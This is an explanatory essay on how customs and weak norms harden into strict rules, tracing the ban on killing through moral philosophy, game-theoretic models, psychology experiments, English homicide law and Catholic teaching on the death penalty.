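# How Weak Norms Harden into Strict Moral Rules: Why "Do Not Kill" Resists Exceptions and What the Rigidity Costs

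## What separates a weak norm from an absolute rule?

Norms are standards of conduct to which people hold themselves and one another, and they vary widely in strength. Hardly anyone minds if a dinner guest wears the wrong shoes, and most people will forgive a broken appointment if there is a decent excuse. But many people believe that nobody may deliberately kill an innocent person, whatever the excuse. Plenty of rules that people now treat as strict began as customs or sensible habits with room for exceptions. Philosophers, lawyers and game theorists have tried to explain how such norms harden, and they disagree about whether the hardening does more good than harm. The dispute is sharpest over killing, because a rule that allows exceptions can let someone talk himself into a murder, while a rule that allows none may require someone to stand by as thousands die.

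### From conventions to absolute rules

A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it. British drivers keep to the left because other British drivers do, and the right would work just as well if everyone switched. A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people expect of one another and disapprove of breaking, such as waiting one's turn in a queue. A shared habit differs from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people prefer to obey a social norm if they believe both that others obey it and that others think people ought to. A norm can exist even where nobody can be seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik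 of Uganda went out alone to avoid sharing their catch, which they would have had no reason to do if the norm of sharing had lapsed.

Some guidance gives way easily. A default is what people do unless they have a reason to do otherwise. For example, a clinic sees patients in the order they arrive unless someone comes in bleeding. A rule of thumb is advice that people drop when the situation plainly calls for something else. "Get to the airport two hours early" is good advice, but following it is pointless if the airline has postponed the flight until the next day.

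A codified rule is a norm in fixed words that people can cite and apply, like a sign reading "No dogs allowed" on a restaurant door. People can treat the same wording differently. A waiter might take the sign as a hint about keeping the place peaceful and let in a sleepy terrier. If he turns away every dog, he is treating the sign as a rigid rule, which means applying it the same way whatever the circumstances. Minimum driving ages usually work like this, so a fifteen-year-old who drives well still has to wait. The legal theorist Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, calls a rule "entrenched" when people take its wording as a reason to act even where its purpose supports doing something else. People who use a rule of thumb follow its purpose rather than its wording. The law-journal article *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* uses the term "serious rule" for one that dictates what to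 do in every case within its terms.

Entrenchment has a drawback, because general words never fit their purpose perfectly. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids cases its purpose would allow, as when the restaurant's sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog. It is under-inclusive when it allows cases its purpose would forbid, such as a customer who arrives with a pig or, in Schauer's example, a bear. Schauer points out that correcting under-inclusion may feel like claiming more authority than correcting over-inclusion. An official who lets in the guide dog merely declines to use a power, while one who throws out the bear stretches the rule to something its makers never mentioned. Better drafting can't remove the problem entirely, because a rule that fits its purpose exactly today may still give the wrong result in a case that nobody imagined when they wrote it.

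An absolute rule is one that no consequences, however bad, can justify breaking. Under the Catholic seal of confession, for example, a priest may not reveal what a penitent has confessed, even to save a life. *Moral Absolutes* explains that people sometimes use "absolute" differently, for a standard that binds everyone in every culture. Such a standard can still allow exceptions, so someone can think that lying is wrong everywhere and still tell a lie to protect a friend.

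### What "strong" can mean

Calling a norm strong may mean that it takes a great deal to outweigh it. Rawling's *Deontology* describes this in terms of the strength of a person's reasons. Suppose, as a toy calculation, that each life saved gives a reason of strength *v* for an act, and that there is a reason of strength *w* against the act because it requires killing one innocent person. Killing one to save *n* is then justified when *nv* is greater than *w*. If a killing counts for no more than the loss of one life, *w* equals *v*, and saving two people is enough. If *w* is a thousand times *v*, the act must save more than a thousand people. Believers in an absolute ban hold that *w* is infinite, so no number of lives saved could justify the killing.

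A norm's strength can also mean how little it leaves to the judgement of whoever applies it. Schauer imagines a police officer with the power to ticket those, and only those, who drive faster than 55 miles an hour. She has to measure speeds, but she doesn't decide which speed is unlawful or who deserves to be let off. If her instructions were to "ensure safe driving", she would have to think about the weather, the traffic and the driver in front of her. Schauer treats these as points on a continuum. An official somewhere in between might decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule that people stick to as one of those merits.

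Then there is breadth of wording. "No animals" forbids more than "No dogs", whatever the penalty and however strictly the waiter enforces it.

These properties often vary independently. A parking limit leaves the warden almost no discretion but carries very little weight. Most people would overstay to help a stranger having a heart attack, and would pay the fine without guilt. A parent's duty to look after a child carries a great deal of weight, even though nearly everything about how to fulfil it is left to judgement. Saying that a norm has "hardened" could therefore mean that it has become weightier, less open to interpretation, or wider in scope, and an argument for one of these changes does not necessarily support the others.

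### Deontology, consequentialism and duties that can lose

Two families of moral theory disagree about what gives a norm its weight. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and in the simplest version the right act is always the one with the best results. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), use the stock case of a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them all. If nothing else is at stake, simple consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. Deontologists hold that a constraint forbids the killing. A constraint is a ban on a kind of act that holds even when the act would prevent more acts of that kind.

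The last part of that definition matters because consequentialists can agree with deontologists in ordinary cases. Rawling notes that a consequentialist can count the killing of an innocent person as very bad in itself, over and above the death. The two disagree in far-fetched cases where killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from killing several. The consequentialist then wants as few killings as possible, while the deontologist still refuses to commit one.

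Deontologists need not be absolutists. Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended absolute rules, but W. D. Ross developed a version of deontology in which every duty can be outweighed. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) describes a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident if he broke the promise. Obviously he should help. A consequentialist would say this is because helping does more good. Ross says the man has two duties, to keep his word and to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances the second is "more of a duty". To show that the two explanations really differ, Ross supposes that keeping the promise and helping somebody else would do exactly equal good. He would not hesitate to keep the promise, so it must carry some weight apart from the good that keeping it does.

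Philosophers now usually call such a duty a pro tanto duty ("to that extent"): one that always counts but that a stronger one can outweigh. Ross's own phrase was "prima facie duty", for which he apologised, because it suggests something that looks like a duty at first sight and may turn out not to be one. He meant that the claim of the promise is perfectly real and remains real when it loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties in his theory: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning services, promoting the general good, and not harming others. (Ross's 1930 list also had headings for justice and self-improvement.)

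Ross thought the duty not to harm more binding than the duty to do good, and wrote that we should not "in general" think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. The words "in general" leave room for exceptions, and elsewhere he allowed one where the evil is "very substantially outweighed by the good". His ban on killing is therefore strong but not absolute. He believed that people can know the general duties with certainty, as they know the axioms of arithmetic, but cannot be certain how the duties balance in a particular case. They have to act on a considered opinion and take a moral risk, which tends to alarm people who want firmer rules.

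### Three versions of "do not kill"

People word the rule against killing in at least three ways, which forbid different things. The table applies each wording, read literally, to four kinds of case.

| Does the wording forbid it? | Do not kill | Do not murder | Never intentionally kill an innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing an attacker in self-defence | Yes | No | No, since the attacker is not innocent |
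| Killing in war | Yes | No, within the laws of war | Not if the target is an enemy soldier; yes if it is a civilian |
| Execution | Yes | No, if lawful | Not if the prisoner is guilty; yes if the executioner knows the prisoner is innocent |
| Bombing an arms factory, foreseeing that people living nearby will die | Yes | Usually no | No, since the bomber does not intend those deaths |

"Do not kill" is the broadest version of the rule, and anyone who held it as an absolute would have to be a pacifist. In a letter printed in The Forward's *You Shall Not Murder*, Berel Lang argued that if the biblical commandment banned all killing, Judaism would have to oppose capital punishment and fighting in wars.

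"Do not murder" is much easier to hold without exceptions than "Do not kill" because murder already means wrongful or unlawful killing, so justified killings are excluded by definition. The rule is strict in that it allows no exceptions, but fairly weak in that somebody must decide which killings are justified before it can be applied.

Rawling illustrates an absolute constraint with "never intentionally kill an innocent person", which is meant to specify in advance which killings are forbidden. This rule is narrower than "do not kill", but it can forbid killings that "do not murder" might not. If a government made it lawful to shoot hostages, that country's courts might no longer count the killings as murder, but the rule against intentionally killing innocent people would still forbid them.

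The word "intentionally" limits the absolute rule, and it reflects the doctrine of double effect, a long-established part of Catholic theology. The doctrine holds that a person may never intend an evil such as the death of an innocent, either as an end or as a means to something better, but may sometimes do what he foresees will cause one. The surgeon who takes the healthy patient's organs kills as a means to saving the five. The bomber in the table does not intend the neighbours' deaths, since his plan would work just as well if they were away. The bombing therefore falls outside the absolute ban and is judged by weighing its good and bad effects in the ordinary way, a test it may well fail.

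The versions that people defend as absolute are usually narrow, with good reason. Alexander and Moore consider a person whose strictest duties cover every death he foresees or fails to prevent. If three people were drowning and he had one rope, he could not justify leaving one of them to save the other two, and he would break an absolute rule whatever he did. He could always obey a ban on intentional killing, however, by not killing. A narrow rule also avoids a problem with accidents. If the absolute duty were simply not to kill an innocent person, a driver who killed someone through carelessness would break the same rule as an assassin.

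Critics reply that the narrow version rests on distinctions too weak to support it. Some, including the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, have argued that foreseeing a death with certainty is indistinguishable from intending it. Such distinctions also invite manoeuvres that the legal scholar Leo Katz calls "avoision", as when a person finds some other aim for an act and then declares the killing a side effect. If the critics are right, the absolute rule has kept its infinite weight by leaving much to the judgement of whoever decides what counts as intended.

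Even the narrow version may be over-inclusive, depending on what one thinks the rule is for. Schauer limits his account to rules that serve a further purpose, and says it does not apply to ultimate moral rules. Someone who thinks the ban exists to keep people alive will say it is over-inclusive because it forbids killing one person to save thousands. But if killing the innocent is wrong in itself, the ban has no further purpose that it could fail to serve.

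### The wording of the commandment

The King James Bible has "Thou shalt not kill", but most newer translations have "You shall not murder". *Does the Torah Differentiate Between Murder and Killing?* (Lockshin, 2016) traces the argument back to the twelfth-century French commentator Rashbam, who held that the Hebrew verb, *ratsah*, always refers to unjustified killing and told his Christian acquaintances that their Latin Bible mistranslated it. Lockshin concludes that the verb almost always means "murder", but Numbers 35 also uses it for accidental killing and for executing a murderer on the evidence of witnesses, where a literal translation would have the murderer "murdered". Biblical law in any case permitted killing in war, in self-defence and as a punishment, so the commandment cannot have worked as an absolute ban on taking human life.

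The broad wording need not lead to that result. According to *Thou Shall not Kill*, an essay first published in Calgary's *Jewish Free Press* in 2000, the medieval philosopher Maimonides held that every killing of a human being violates the commandment, even when other considerations override it. In modern terms, he read "do not kill" as a pro tanto duty more than seven centuries before Ross.

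## How does a custom become a codified rule?

Maimonides was interpreting a rule that already had fixed wording and religious authority, but most norms start with neither. People happen to do something the same way, come to count on one another to do it, and then begin to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Later somebody may put the norm into words, and a court or a church may take charge of applying it. Many customs never go through all these stages, and some rules skip the early ones, as when a parliament bans something that nearly everyone does.

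### From habit to shared expectation

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis studied regularities that people could have settled differently. Everyone eats and sleeps, but nobody would call these conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on the subject. Lewis's example came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got an engaged tone, and if both waited, they stayed cut off. It became the practice for the original caller to ring back while the other person waited, though the reverse would have worked just as well.

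*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the core of Lewis's account with a game in which two players each choose A or B and do well only if they match. Both choosing A and both choosing B are Nash equilibria, since neither player would gain by switching alone. A group has a convention when it has settled on one of these equilibria. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that people expect one another to conform, know that others expect it, and so on. Such a practice hardly needs policing, because an Oberlin resident who ignored the convention about who calls back after a call is cut off would have failed to get through.

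Other practices do need policing, because each person would gain by breaking them. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, use the example of two people who can do each other favours. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each instead of 3. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) that situations of this kind generate the norms that solve them. Suppose the neighbours' disapproval takes 3 points from anyone who refuses a favour. Helping is now the better choice whatever the other person does, because refusing someone who helps gives 2 points instead of 3, and refusing someone who refuses gives −2 instead of 0.

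It is less obvious why the neighbours would punish the offender. Bendor and Swistak ask why A should punish B for what B did to C, and they prove that patterns of behaviour in repeated games of this sort are not stable if only the victims retaliate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that there may be a further norm of punishing people who fail to punish, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms notes that someone must then enforce that norm too.

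Ullmann-Margalit's account also doesn't show that norms arise because they solve problems, which is a common criticism of such explanations. Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm avoid this gap because they refer only to what people prefer and expect. Expecting others to conform was enough in Oberlin, but it isn't enough for favours, because someone who is sure that everyone else will help has even more to gain by refusing. Bicchieri therefore also requires a belief that others think people ought to conform, and much of the experimental work is about where that belief comes from.

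### From "people do" to "people should"

One source of rules is a tendency to treat what is common as right. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told participants about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who typically did different things, such as playing with different toys. Participants then saw individuals who fitted in or didn't, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought it bad for individuals to differ from their group. The tendency weakened with age, and the adults in the study did not share it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes children who similarly disapproved of a group member for listening to the wrong kind of music, and explained why with phrases like "that's not allowed".

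Based on five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian argue that people tend to explain a pattern by the nature of the things involved and overlook its history. For example, people suppose that lovers give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and conclude that giving roses is a good thing to do.

Adults may be less likely than children to disapprove of Hibbles with the wrong toys, but they still judge behaviour partly by how common it is. In nine experiments, Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, varied how common generous and selfish behaviour was within a group. Participants judged both kinds more moral when they were common than when they were rare. Karolinska Institutet (2017), where some of the team worked, suggested that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time. It would also help explain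 why they persist, since each person who conforms makes the behaviour a little more common.

The effect depends a good deal on what people are judging. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people. Participants read about someone talking in a library, for example, or cheating on a test or stealing a colleague's lunch. They rated the act, learned that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing it, and rated it again. When the five studies with before-and-after ratings were pooled, hearing that a questionable act was common raised people's estimates of how much others approved of it by 0.81 standard deviations, and their estimates of how moral others thought it was by 0.47. Their own view of whether it was moral did not measurably change (0.007).

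The information also moved beliefs about approval less for harmful acts than for breaches of convention, by about six points on a 100-point scale. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* reports a similar pattern: an act seemed more acceptable when more people did it, but mainly if it was already morally neutral. Commonness therefore seems a good explanation of how queuing becomes an obligation, but a poor one of why people think murder is wrong.

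People also don't simply punish whatever is unusual. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, had participants play prisoner's dilemmas for points against a series of partners. They truthfully told participants beforehand whether most partners would cooperate or defect, and the majority was always 60 percent. After each round, participants could spend up to 3 points to take as many as 30 from their partner. When most partners defected, participants who defected punished cooperators far less often than participants who cooperated punished defectors when most partners cooperated. If participants had only wanted conformity, they would have punished as readily in both cases. Still, they punished defectors more when most partners cooperated, so being unusual did make a bad act look worse.

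### How warnings turn into bans

Putting a norm into words can harden it, even if nobody intends that. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, borrowed the Hibbles and Glerks for an experiment in which participants passed warnings along chains. The first participants read that it was unsafe for Glerks to eat purple berries because they were poisonous to Glerks. Each then imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote down what to tell a child. The next participants read one of those messages instead of the original and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. Other chains started with warnings about rivers, trees, bushes and caves.

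The first generation had read nothing about a rule, yet average agreement that the act was "forbidden" rose from 3.48 among people who had read only the original to 4.32 in the fourth generation, on a scale from 1 to 6. Agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Many of the messages no longer gave the reason, since "Don't eat the purple berries" is shorter than an explanation and just as useful to a child. People who received an instruction without a reason tended to take it for a rule.

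A ban could emerge even when the original text didn't say the berries were dangerous to Glerks. When it said only that Glerks found them "icky", later generations came to think that eating them was both forbidden and unsafe. In another version, the berries were unsafe for Hibbles, and Glerk parents ended up forbidding their own children to eat them. Partington and colleagues also tried starting with a ban and no reason. The ban largely survived, and some participants made up a reason, telling the next generation that the berries were dangerous.

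The shifts in the main study were under a point on a six-point scale, among American adults writing to strangers about imaginary creatures. Real parents, unlike these participants, can answer questions and repeat themselves. But the mechanism is plausible, and exceptions could disappear this way without anyone deciding to remove them. If somebody discovered an antidote to the poisonous berries, a Glerk who had heard only the ban, and not the reason for it, couldn't tell that eating one was now fine.

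### What an authority adds

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a society with rules about violence, theft and promises but no legislature, courts or officials. He called such rules of conduct "primary rules" and thought that only a small, close-knit society in a stable environment could live by them alone. In any other society, a system of primary rules alone would have three defects.

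People would sometimes be uncertain what the rules were, with no text or official to settle the matter. Hart's remedy was a "rule of recognition", an agreed test for what counts as a rule, which could be as simple as whether it is carved on a certain public monument. Custom would also be slow to change. Optional conduct might gradually become usual and then obligatory, and old obligations might fade as people stopped objecting to breaches, but nobody could alter a rule on purpose. The remedy is "rules of change", which give someone the power to make and repeal rules. Finally, enforcement would be inefficient. Arguments about whether a person had broken a rule could go on forever, and punishing offenders would be left to the victims or anyone else who chose to do it. "Rules of adjudication" set out who may decide such disputes and how. Hart called all three remedies "secondary rules", because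 they are rules about rules.

Zdybel's *Spontaneous norms among heterogeneous agents* models how the first and last of these defects combine. Two buyers deal repeatedly with sellers, who sometimes deliver late or send shoddy goods. The buyers can force a seller to make amends only if they both protest, and each loses something by protesting. Neither buyer knows which lapses the other minds, so a buyer will protest only if he is confident enough that the other shares his view. He needs more confidence if the offence is rare, because the other buyer will have fewer chances to return the favour. Custom therefore works for frequent offences that everyone obviously resents, but works badly for unusual or disputed ones, where each person may wait for somebody else to object.

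A court can announce what counts as an offence, so people no longer have to guess at one another's opinions. The need for agreement tends to favour sharp categories even without a court, but an authority can also handle fine distinctions. It can write exceptions into the rule, and Hart held that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule. Whether exceptions survive codification therefore depends on how the authority treats them, and authorities have treated exceptions to rules against killing very differently.

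### From blood money to the king's pardon

In Anglo-Saxon England a killing was mainly a matter between two families. The victim's relatives could take revenge or accept a payment called the wergild, or "man price". In Wessex this was 200 shillings for an ordinary free man and 1,200 for a nobleman. King Alfred's laws, from the late ninth century, allowed a man to fight without starting a feud if he was defending his lord or found another man behind closed doors with his wife. But most killers had to pay, whatever their excuse. A legal treatise of about 1115 still repeated the maxim that someone who does wrong unknowingly must knowingly make amends.

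Kings gradually took over the punishment of killers. In the 940s King Edmund ordered that only the killer himself should face the feud, and gave him a year to pay compensation. The laws of King Cnut, some eighty years later, listed secret killing among the crimes for which no payment could atone. By the early thirteenth century homicide was a felony, for which the royal courts could hang the killer and the Crown took his goods. The victim's relatives could still bring a prosecution, but they could no longer settle the case for a payment.

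Holding everyone who caused a death liable makes some sense when the penalty is a payment to the bereaved, but it makes less sense when the penalty is hanging. The courts acquitted people who had killed a thief caught in the act or an outlaw resisting arrest, but not people who had killed by accident or in ordinary self-defence. Under the Statute of Gloucester of 1278, a person in the second group waited in prison for a trial. If the jury accepted the story, the judges reported it to the king, who could choose to pardon the killer. These pardons soon became routine, though the killer still lost his goods.

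Self-defence had therefore stopped being an exception within the rule and become grounds for a royal pardon. To qualify, the killer was supposed to have had no means of escape and no other way to save his life. Jurors often thought this too harsh and adjusted the facts. Thomas Green's *Verdict According to Conscience* (1985) compares what coroners recorded soon after a death with what juries later said at the trial. In one fourteenth-century case, the coroner heard that a husband had come home, found another man with his wife and killed him with a hatchet. At the trial, the jury said that the lover had attacked the husband with a knife and blocked his way out. The jurors were still applying Alfred's exception for wronged husbands, though it was no longer law.

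In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone wrote that judges usually allowed or even directed a plain acquittal in clear cases of accident or self-defence, to spare people the expense of a pardon. Parliament did not abolish the remaining penalties for such killings until 1828, 550 years after the Statute of Gloucester. For most of that time the written rule was much stricter than the practice, so anyone who knew only the rule would have misjudged a defendant's chances.

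### From "very rare" to "inadmissible"

The Catholic Church dealt with an exception differently when it changed its teaching on the death penalty. In 1992 its Catechism, an official summary of doctrine, allowed the state to execute people "in cases of extreme gravity". The 1997 revision allowed execution only if nothing else could effectively defend human lives against an aggressor. It added, quoting Pope John Paul II, that such cases were very rare, "if not practically nonexistent". In August 2018 Pope Francis replaced the paragraph with one that calls the death penalty "inadmissible" because it attacks the inviolability and dignity of the person.

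This change widened the ban on intentional killing to protect the guilty as well as the innocent. It did not give the rule against killing the innocent any more weight, because Catholic teaching already treated that rule as absolute. There was also no equivalent of the English pardon, since a government that thinks its case is special cannot ask the pope for an exception.

The 2018 text gives several reasons, which do not all support the same kind of ban. One is that modern prisons can protect the public without taking away the prisoner's chance of redemption. If that were the only reason, the ban would depend on having such prisons. Suppose a civil war destroys a country's jails, and the authorities have no other way to stop a captured warlord from ordering more massacres. The 1997 wording would allow them to execute him, and the argument from modern prisons would give little reason not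 to. But the text also says that people keep their dignity even after committing very serious crimes, and that reason applies to the warlord even when there are no jails.

The word "inadmissible" left room for dispute because it is not "intrinsically evil", the Church's usual term for acts that nothing could justify. The Vatican's doctrinal office said that the revision developed earlier teaching and did not contradict it. Critics such as the philosopher Edward Feser replied that earlier popes had taught that execution could be legitimate in principle, so the Church could not now declare it always wrong. In 2024 the same office issued the declaration *Dignitas Infinita*, which states that the death penalty violates human dignity "regardless of the circumstances", a position much closer to an absolute rule. In 32 years, Catholic teaching had gone from a permission for grave cases, to a permission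 that almost never applied, to a ban that no longer seems to depend on whether the prisons work.

### Why rules outlast their reasons

Losing sight of the reason is part of the explanation for a rule's survival. Partington and colleagues suggest that shaking hands may have begun as a way of showing that neither person was carrying a weapon. People now shake hands because it is the right thing to do, and the decline of the sword has made no difference. (They add that a norm whose purpose nobody remembers can also be easier to overturn, including when the purpose still matters.)

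But a norm may survive even if everyone can see that another would be better. Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, model a group of *n* people who punish anyone departing from the current norm. Following norm 1 costs a person *c*₁ and produces a benefit *b*₁, which the whole group shares equally. Norm 2 has its own cost and benefit, *c*₂ and *b*₂. A lone dissenter who follows norm 2 quarrels with each of the others, and every quarrel costs her *p* for being punished and *k* for punishing back. She gains by switching only if

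(*c*₁ − *b*₁/*n*) − (*c*₂ − *b*₂/*n*) > (*n* − 1)(*p* + *k*).

In a hypothetical group of 20, each person gives up 10 points to follow either norm, but produces a benefit for the group of 20 points under the old norm and 200 under the new one. If everyone switched, each person's net gain would rise from 10 to 190. A lone dissenter receives only a twentieth of the benefit she produces, so she gains 9 by switching. If she loses just 1 point in total from each quarrel with the other 19 members, she loses 19 and is better off conforming. Noblit and Hadfield find that a single reformer can overcome this if quarrelling with her is worse than quarrelling with everyone else combined, but they describe the conditions for this as highly restrictive.

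The problem can arise without punishment. In *Norms and norm change*, Alger (2025) gives each person a threshold, the share of others who must act before that person will. Suppose a new technology makes some costly act, such as installing solar panels, worthwhile for the community. Everyone's threshold falls, but if nobody's falls to zero, nobody goes first, even if everyone agrees the act is right. People may also be wrong about what others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

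Norms can still change. In Zdybel's model, they survive small shocks to what people believe about one another but collapse after large ones. Bendor and Swistak prove that wasteful norms can be stable but that efficient ones are more stable, so groups have some tendency to move towards better norms, though this may take a very long time.

Codification should make a rule easier to remove, because a legislature can repeal a law but not a custom. Noblit and Hadfield's model has no legislature, and its dissenter would do much better with one. But a custom fades once people stop caring about it, while a written or judge-made rule stays available to anyone who looks it up until someone repeals it. In 1817 an English jury acquitted Abraham Thornton of murdering a young woman, Mary Ashford. Her brother then brought a private prosecution, a right victims' relatives had held since the Middle Ages. Thornton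 responded by claiming another medieval right, trial by combat, and threw down a glove in court. No English court had held such a fight for centuries, but Parliament had never abolished the right. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, ruled in 1818 that judges had to state the law as it was, not as they might wish it to be. The brother declined to fight, Thornton went free, and Parliament abolished both rights the following year.

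## Why do enforced norms settle on sharp lines?

Neighbours can enforce a custom by disapproval only if they disapprove of the same things. In Zdybel's model, two buyers had to protest together before a seller would make amends. This need to act together may explain why so many norms forbid a kind of act even though what people care about is a matter of degree. People presumably support the ban on chemical weapons because they want less death and suffering, but it covers a gas attack that kills ten people and not a bombardment that kills ten thousand. In August 2013 Syrian forces attacked suburbs of Damascus with sarin, and President Obama considered military strikes. Critics asked why he had done so little before then, when the civil war had already killed about 100,000 people.

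Other bans on weapons have the same form. Examples in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* range from a church council's 1139 ruling against using crossbows on Christians to modern treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Such bans are under-inclusive, since they allow bombardment, and they may also be over-inclusive. In 1945 President Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or more humane than conventional weapons on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima. The United States did not use it, and about 7,000 Americans and 20,000 Japanese died in the battle.

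### A game with two witnesses

*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) explains sharp lines with a game. Two witnesses learn of a wrong, and each decides, without consulting the other, whether to punish it. Each wants to punish only if the other does, perhaps because a lone punisher faces retaliation. The table gives one witness's payoffs in the paper's example.

| | The other punishes | The other holds back |
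|---|---|---|
| **She punishes** | *a* = 4 | *b* = 0 |
| **She holds back** | *c* = 2 | *d* = 4 |

The game requires *a* to be greater than *c*, and *d* to be greater than *b*, so that matching the other witness is always better. Suppose she thinks the other will punish with probability *r*. On average she gets *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* from punishing and *rc* + (1 − *r*)*d* from holding back. Punishing is the better choice if *r* is greater than

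*p* = (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

Here *p* is 4/6, or about 0.67, so she will punish only if she is at least two-thirds sure of company.

Now suppose that France and the United States have a norm of imposing sanctions on any government that kills more than 10,000 civilians. Each makes its own estimate of the deaths, which may be up to 1,000 too high or too low. If the American estimate is exactly 10,000, the French one is as likely to be below 10,000 as above it, so the Americans think there is a 50% chance that France will impose sanctions. Imposing sanctions then gives the Americans an average payoff of 2 (half of 4 plus half of 0), and holding back gives them 3 (half of 2 plus half of 4), so they hold back.

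An estimate slightly above 10,000 is not much more reassuring. In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the paper, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the other country's estimate is also over the line. By that formula, the Americans need an estimate of about 10,370 to be two-thirds sure that France's is above 10,000. But the French can work this out, and if the Americans will act only above 10,370, France needs an estimate of about 10,730. The Americans can work that out too, and the line rises by the same amount each time until neither country punishes anyone.

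The threshold can also move down. If the payoff for punishing alone were 3 instead of 0, *p* would be 0.33, and each country would want to punish at estimates slightly below the threshold. The threshold would keep falling until the countries punished every government. In this version of the game, a threshold is stable only if *p* is exactly one half. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread and a few players tried new ones at random. Populations that began with a threshold ended up always punishing or never punishing.

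A norm against using chemical weapons doesn't unravel in this way. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the government has used them, and each witness's test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. A witness whose test is positive can be 79% sure that the other's was positive too:

(0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05²)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.79.

With the payoffs in the table, she gets about 3.2 from punishing and 2.4 from holding back. If her test is negative, there is only a 6% chance that the other's was positive, and she holds back. Neither result puts that chance close to 50%, so she never has the doubts that a country with an estimate of 10,001 would have.

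Turning the threshold into a yes-or-no question, such as "Were there more than 10,000 deaths?", doesn't help the countries, because one that gets an estimate of 10,001 still knows it was close to the threshold.

### How sharp does the line have to be?

A threshold can hold if harm is graded on a coarse scale. If there are ten grades and each witness may be wrong by one, a threshold holds when *p* is between 0.33 and 0.67. With twenty grades and errors of up to two, *p* must be between 0.4 and 0.6, and the range keeps shrinking as the scale gets finer. A group might therefore treat "serious" wrongs differently from "minor" ones even if it could not enforce a line at 10,000 deaths. If harm follows a bell curve, one threshold can be an equilibrium, but *p* and the spread of the curve determine where it falls, regardless of which threshold would do the most good. In the simulations, the population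 drifted away from this threshold too.

But even a yes-or-no question doesn't always make a norm enforceable. If only one government in a hundred used chemical weapons, the same 5% error rate would make most positive tests false alarms, and a witness with a positive test would be less than 20% sure that the other witness had one too. A high error rate also makes enforcement harder, which matters for the rule "never intentionally kill an innocent person". Whether a killing was intentional is a yes-or-no question, but witnesses can easily get it wrong. If they misjudge it 30% of the time and the other figures stay the same, a witness who thinks a killing was intentional is only 45% sure that the other agrees, so she won't punish. A village can much more easily enforce a cruder rule that every killer must pay, whatever his excuse. This may partly explain why Anglo-Saxon law paid so little attention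 to intention, though the model can't establish that.

Some categories also depend on a matter of degree. Hoffman and colleagues argue that a complete ban on torture is sustainable, whereas permission to torture when it prevents more suffering than it causes is not, because witnesses would have to compare two uncertain amounts of suffering. But the United Nations convention against torture defines torture as inflicting "severe" pain or suffering, and witnesses may disagree about what is severe.

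Even with a perfectly clear category, the witnesses may do nothing. If each expects the other to hold back whatever the test shows, both will, which is also an equilibrium. In 2013 Britain's House of Commons voted against joining a planned strike on Syria, and Obama dropped the plan when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Hoffman and colleagues defend Obama's concern with the chemical weapons ban, arguing that it saves some lives and that a norm against killing too many civilians would be harder to maintain. That is a reasonable defence of the ban, but it doesn't show that sharp lines generally do good. Their other examples include the "one drop" rule of the segregated American South, which classed anyone with any African ancestry as black. The rule gave white people a clear line to enforce together, which a norm based on shades of skin colour would not have done.

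### Why courts can use thresholds

Hoffman and colleagues identify several conditions under which a threshold can survive. It can survive if the witnesses see the facts exactly. For example, Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when a large public thermometer reads at least 95 degrees, since everyone can see the same number. A threshold can also survive if the witnesses don't need to coordinate. Someone can refuse to date anybody shorter than she is without wondering whether other people have the same policy. Finally, it can survive if the witnesses commit themselves in advance. France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they bound themselves to meet at the United Nations and go through all their estimates together.

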